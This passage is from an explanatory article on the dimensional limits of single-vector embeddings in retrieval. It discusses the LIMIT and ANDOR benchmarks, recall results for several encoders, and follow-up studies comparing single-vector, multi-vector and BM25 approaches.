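Weller and colleagues also looked for the limit by experiment. They used gradient descent to adjust the document and query vectors directly, with no text involved and one query for every pair of documents. They trained on the same pairs they tested, and added documents until the optimisation could no longer get every pair right.

| Dimensions | 4 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 45 |
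|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most documents with every pair retrievable | 10 | 36 | 120 | 261 | 460 | 626 |

They fitted a cubic curve to the results for 4 to 45 dimensions and extended it to larger ones. The curve gives limits of about 500,000 documents at 512 dimensions, 4 million at 1,024 and 250 million at 4,096. They treated these limits as best cases, since a real encoder has to compute its vectors from text and handle queries it has never seen.

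The extrapolation is long, since 1,024 is more than 20 times the largest number of dimensions tested. The experiment also measures only what one training procedure finds, not what is possible. Five dimensions are enough for every pair in a collection of any size, but the optimisation in five dimensions stopped at 14 documents.

Wang and colleagues fitted more documents than the cubic curve predicts, even though their method had fewer free numbers to optimise. They optimised only the document vectors and used the average of two documents' vectors as the query for that pair. Each doubling of the collection took only about three more dimensions. If that trend continued, 4 million documents would need fewer than 100 dimensions, though this extrapolation is as uncertain as the other one. The training objective also matters. Bangachev and colleagues found that a sigmoid loss, which scores each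 query–document pair separately, succeeded in much smaller dimensions than InfoNCE, the objective that Weller and colleagues used.

### The LIMIT dataset

Weller and colleagues tested real encoders on this problem with LIMIT, a dataset written in plain sentences. It has 50,000 documents, each listing just under 50 things that an invented person likes. The 1,000 queries have the form "Who likes apples?", and each has exactly two right answers. All of the answers come from the same 46 people, who can be paired in 1,035 ways, so the queries cover nearly every pair. A smaller version contains only these 46 people's documents.

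The table shows recall, the percentage of relevant documents that appear among the first 2, 10 or 100 results. It also gives the encoders' scores on BEIR, an established collection of search tasks that MTEB uses.

| System | Dimensions | BEIR | LIMIT, first 2 | LIMIT, first 100 | 46 documents, first 2 | 46 documents, first 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 62.8 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 19.0 | 52.3 |
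| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 62.7 | 1.6 | 10.0 | 33.7 | 72.4 |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 57.4 | 2.4 | 12.9 | 38.4 | 75.4 |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 57.1 | 1.3 | 8.3 | 29.5 | 68.1 |
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 56.4 | 3.0 | 18.9 | 54.3 | 90.0 |
| Snowflake Arctic | 1,024 | 55.2 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 19.4 | 54.9 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (many vectors) | 128 per token | not reported | 23.1 | 54.8 | 83.5 | 97.6 |
| BM25 (word counts) | one per word | not reported | 85.7 | 93.6 | 97.8 | 100 |

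Of the six encoders, Qwen3 Embedding scores highest on BEIR and second lowest on LIMIT. Across all six, the rank correlation between BEIR score and LIMIT recall in the first 100 results is 0.03, so the established benchmark did not predict this weakness.

Some of the recall figures for the small version look better than they are, because a random ordering of its 46 documents would place 22% of the right ones in the top ten. When Weller and colleagues cut Gemini's embeddings to two dimensions, recall was 23.0%, barely above chance. Longer embeddings from the same model did better, which fits the idea that dimension matters. But the optimised vectors handled 47 documents with only 12 dimensions, so Gemini's 3,072 should be more than enough for 46.

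BM25 does well because the queries use the same words as the documents. When Weller and colleagues replaced the listed items in the small version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's recall fell by more than 89%, while Qwen3's fell by about 39%. BM25 also represents each document as a single vector, with one entry for every word in the vocabulary. LIMIT is therefore hard for the short, dense vectors that trained encoders produce, but a long enough vector can solve it.

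GTE-ModernColBERT is a multi-vector model. It keeps a vector for every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, and scores a document by

score = Σ_q max_p (q · p),

where q runs over the query's token vectors and p over the document's. The vector for "apples" in the query only has to match one vector in the document. A single vector has to combine all the likes. If 48 likes had perpendicular vectors of length 1, their sum, rescaled to length 1, would have a cosine of only 1/√48, or 0.14, with each of them.

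Language models that read the query and the documents together do not have this problem either. Gemini 2.5 Pro received all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries in one prompt and answered every query correctly. Like Llama in the negation test, it would be too slow to search a large collection.

### Dimension or training

The results on the two versions of LIMIT suggest that the number of combinations is not the main difficulty. Both versions have the same queries and the same pairs of relevant documents, drawn from the same 46. Promptriever's recall in the top two results falls from 54.3% to 3.0% when 49,954 irrelevant documents are added to the collection. Most of the loss comes from irrelevant documents that score too high.

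*On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect, which researchers call drowning in documents. In a simple mathematical model with single vectors, the chance that a random irrelevant document outscores a relevant one shrinks exponentially with d/n, where n is here the number of items a document lists. With multiple vectors, it shrinks exponentially with d/log n, which is much faster for long lists. Adding a million web passages to a collection of scientific abstracts reduced single-vector recall in the first ten results by roughly 20%.

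They also pointed out that dimension cannot explain the failure on LIMIT, since five dimensions are enough for its table of right answers. A simpler scheme separates right answers from wrong ones by a comfortable margin. LIMIT's queries and documents draw on 1,850 different items, so an encoder could give each item its own dimension. A document would then score 0.14 for each item it lists and 0 for any other item. Gemini Embedding and Qwen3 Embedding both have more than 1,850 dimensions, so they have room for this. But an encoder built this way would be useless for anything else, like Potash's vectors of labels. A general encoder has to represent the 1,850 items with the same dimensions it uses for everything else.

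Weller and colleagues gave an ordinary encoder extra training to test whether unfamiliar text was the problem. Training on the test queries raised recall in the first ten results to 98.4%, even with 32 dimensions. With training on similar sentences about other items, recall reached only 2.8%, and they concluded that unfamiliar text was not the cause. Two later papers repeated the experiment by splitting LIMIT's own queries at random into training and test sets.

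| Experiment | Test queries | Results counted | Single vector (%) | Multiple vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weller and colleagues | Items absent from training | First 10 | at most 2.8 | not tested |
| S and colleagues | Random split | First 10 | about 1, then 40 after training | 40, then 98 after training |
| Wikum and colleagues | Random split | First 2 | 6.8 after training | 99.8 after training |

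The third row comes from *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026). The three experiments used different models, training procedures and cut-offs, so their numbers are not directly comparable. S and colleagues showed that training can help a great deal, which is evidence against Weller and colleagues' conclusion. But after that training, recall on MS MARCO, a large web-search dataset, fell by more than 40% for their single-vector models and by about 1% for the multi-vector models. Truong and colleagues also improved one task at the expense of others when they trained an encoder on negation.

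Wikum and colleagues measured how much of the problem lies in the document vectors. For each query in 20 search datasets, they kept the document vectors fixed and used the right answers to compute the best query vector they could. These vectors retrieved at least 95% of the right documents on nearly all the datasets, even with the small encoder DistilBERT. Trained query encoders rarely retrieved more than half. On BRIGHT, a set of difficult questions that need reasoning, a fine-tuned Qwen3 model retrieved 98.2% of the right documents for its training queries and 24.5% for new ones.

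The high ceiling is weak evidence that the document vectors are good. If a query has only one right document and all vectors have length 1, using that document's own vector as the query ranks it first. Nearly any set of document vectors will therefore have a high ceiling on queries with few right answers. Computing the query vector from the words of the query is harder, and the gap between 98.2% and 24.5% shows how badly that can fail. Wikum and colleagues accept that better training might narrow the gap.

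They also proved that good query vectors can exist and still be very hard to learn. In their artificial task, the correct documents depend on whether the query contains an odd or even number of certain keywords, so adding one keyword can change the whole answer. A small network can represent this rule. But any learner that uses only averages over the training data, as ordinary gradient descent does under some conditions, needs exponentially many measurements to do better than chance. A learner that can use individual examples can recover the rule quickly by solving linear equations. Real searches rarely depend on whether a keyword count is odd or even, so the proof shows that such a barrier is possible, but not that current encoders face it.

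### Whether real queries need so many combinations

Even a correct bound on retrieving every combination would matter little if users only ever wanted a few of them. LIMIT tests unusually many combinations. Weller and colleagues measured how much each query's correct answers overlap with other queries' answers, and the average was 28.5 for LIMIT and no more than 0.6 for four existing datasets.

They reply that existing datasets contain few combinations because collecting human judgements is expensive. QUEST, a dataset of queries such as "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels", has 325,000 documents and 20 right answers per query, which allows about 7 × 10^91 different answer sets, but it contains only 3,357 queries. Anyone can create new combinations by joining conditions with "and" or "or". VentureBeat gives an example from programming, where almost any two proposed changes to a program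 may be relevant to the same piece of code.

This makes it likely that some real systems will need many combinations, but not that they will need all of them. A company whose customers ask for a few thousand sets can learn little from a bound for every set of 100 documents. Weller and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot predict which combinations an encoder will fail on, and that their bound does not cover a system that is allowed to make some mistakes.

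### Several vectors per text

*Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) points out that Weller and colleagues suggested multi-vector models as a way around the limit but did not prove that they are more powerful. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) proved that they are more powerful for ranking in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*. In their task, a document must meet all m conditions in a query, and can meet each one in any of several ways. Single vectors need a number of dimensions that grows exponentially with m, while the total size of the multi-vector representation grows as m⁶.

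Even for m = 2, the proof's construction uses vectors with about 772 million entries, so it does not show that a single vector fails at realistic sizes. To test realistic cases, Agarwal and colleagues built ANDOR, a set of shopping queries. A customer might want something black, cream or brown, in denim or satin, and suitable for the office or the beach. The collection has 50,000 products, and each query has seven to nine such conditions and exactly two right answers.

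A simple single-vector scheme with one dimension per attribute fails here because it adds up all the matches. A jacket that comes in three acceptable colours but no acceptable fabric can outscore one that comes in one acceptable colour and one acceptable fabric. A multi-vector model can use one query vector per condition and count only the best match for each, so extra colours cannot make up for the missing fabric.

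The most direct comparison uses Jina Embeddings v4, which produces both single-vector and multi-vector embeddings from the same network. After Agarwal and colleagues trained both versions together on ANDOR, the multi-vector version retrieved about twice as many of the right products in the first two results as the single-vector version, and 62% more in the first 100. Multi-vector models also kept their advantage on LIMIT after training, but ANDOR is harder, and even they got worse on it as the number of acceptable options grew.

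The single vector has 2,048 numbers, while the multi-vector version has 128 for each token, so the multi-vector version takes up more space for any text longer than 16 tokens. Part of its advantage could therefore come from storing more numbers, as it did for the longer embeddings on SentEval. Comparing the two at equal storage would separate this effect from the effect of using multiple vectors.
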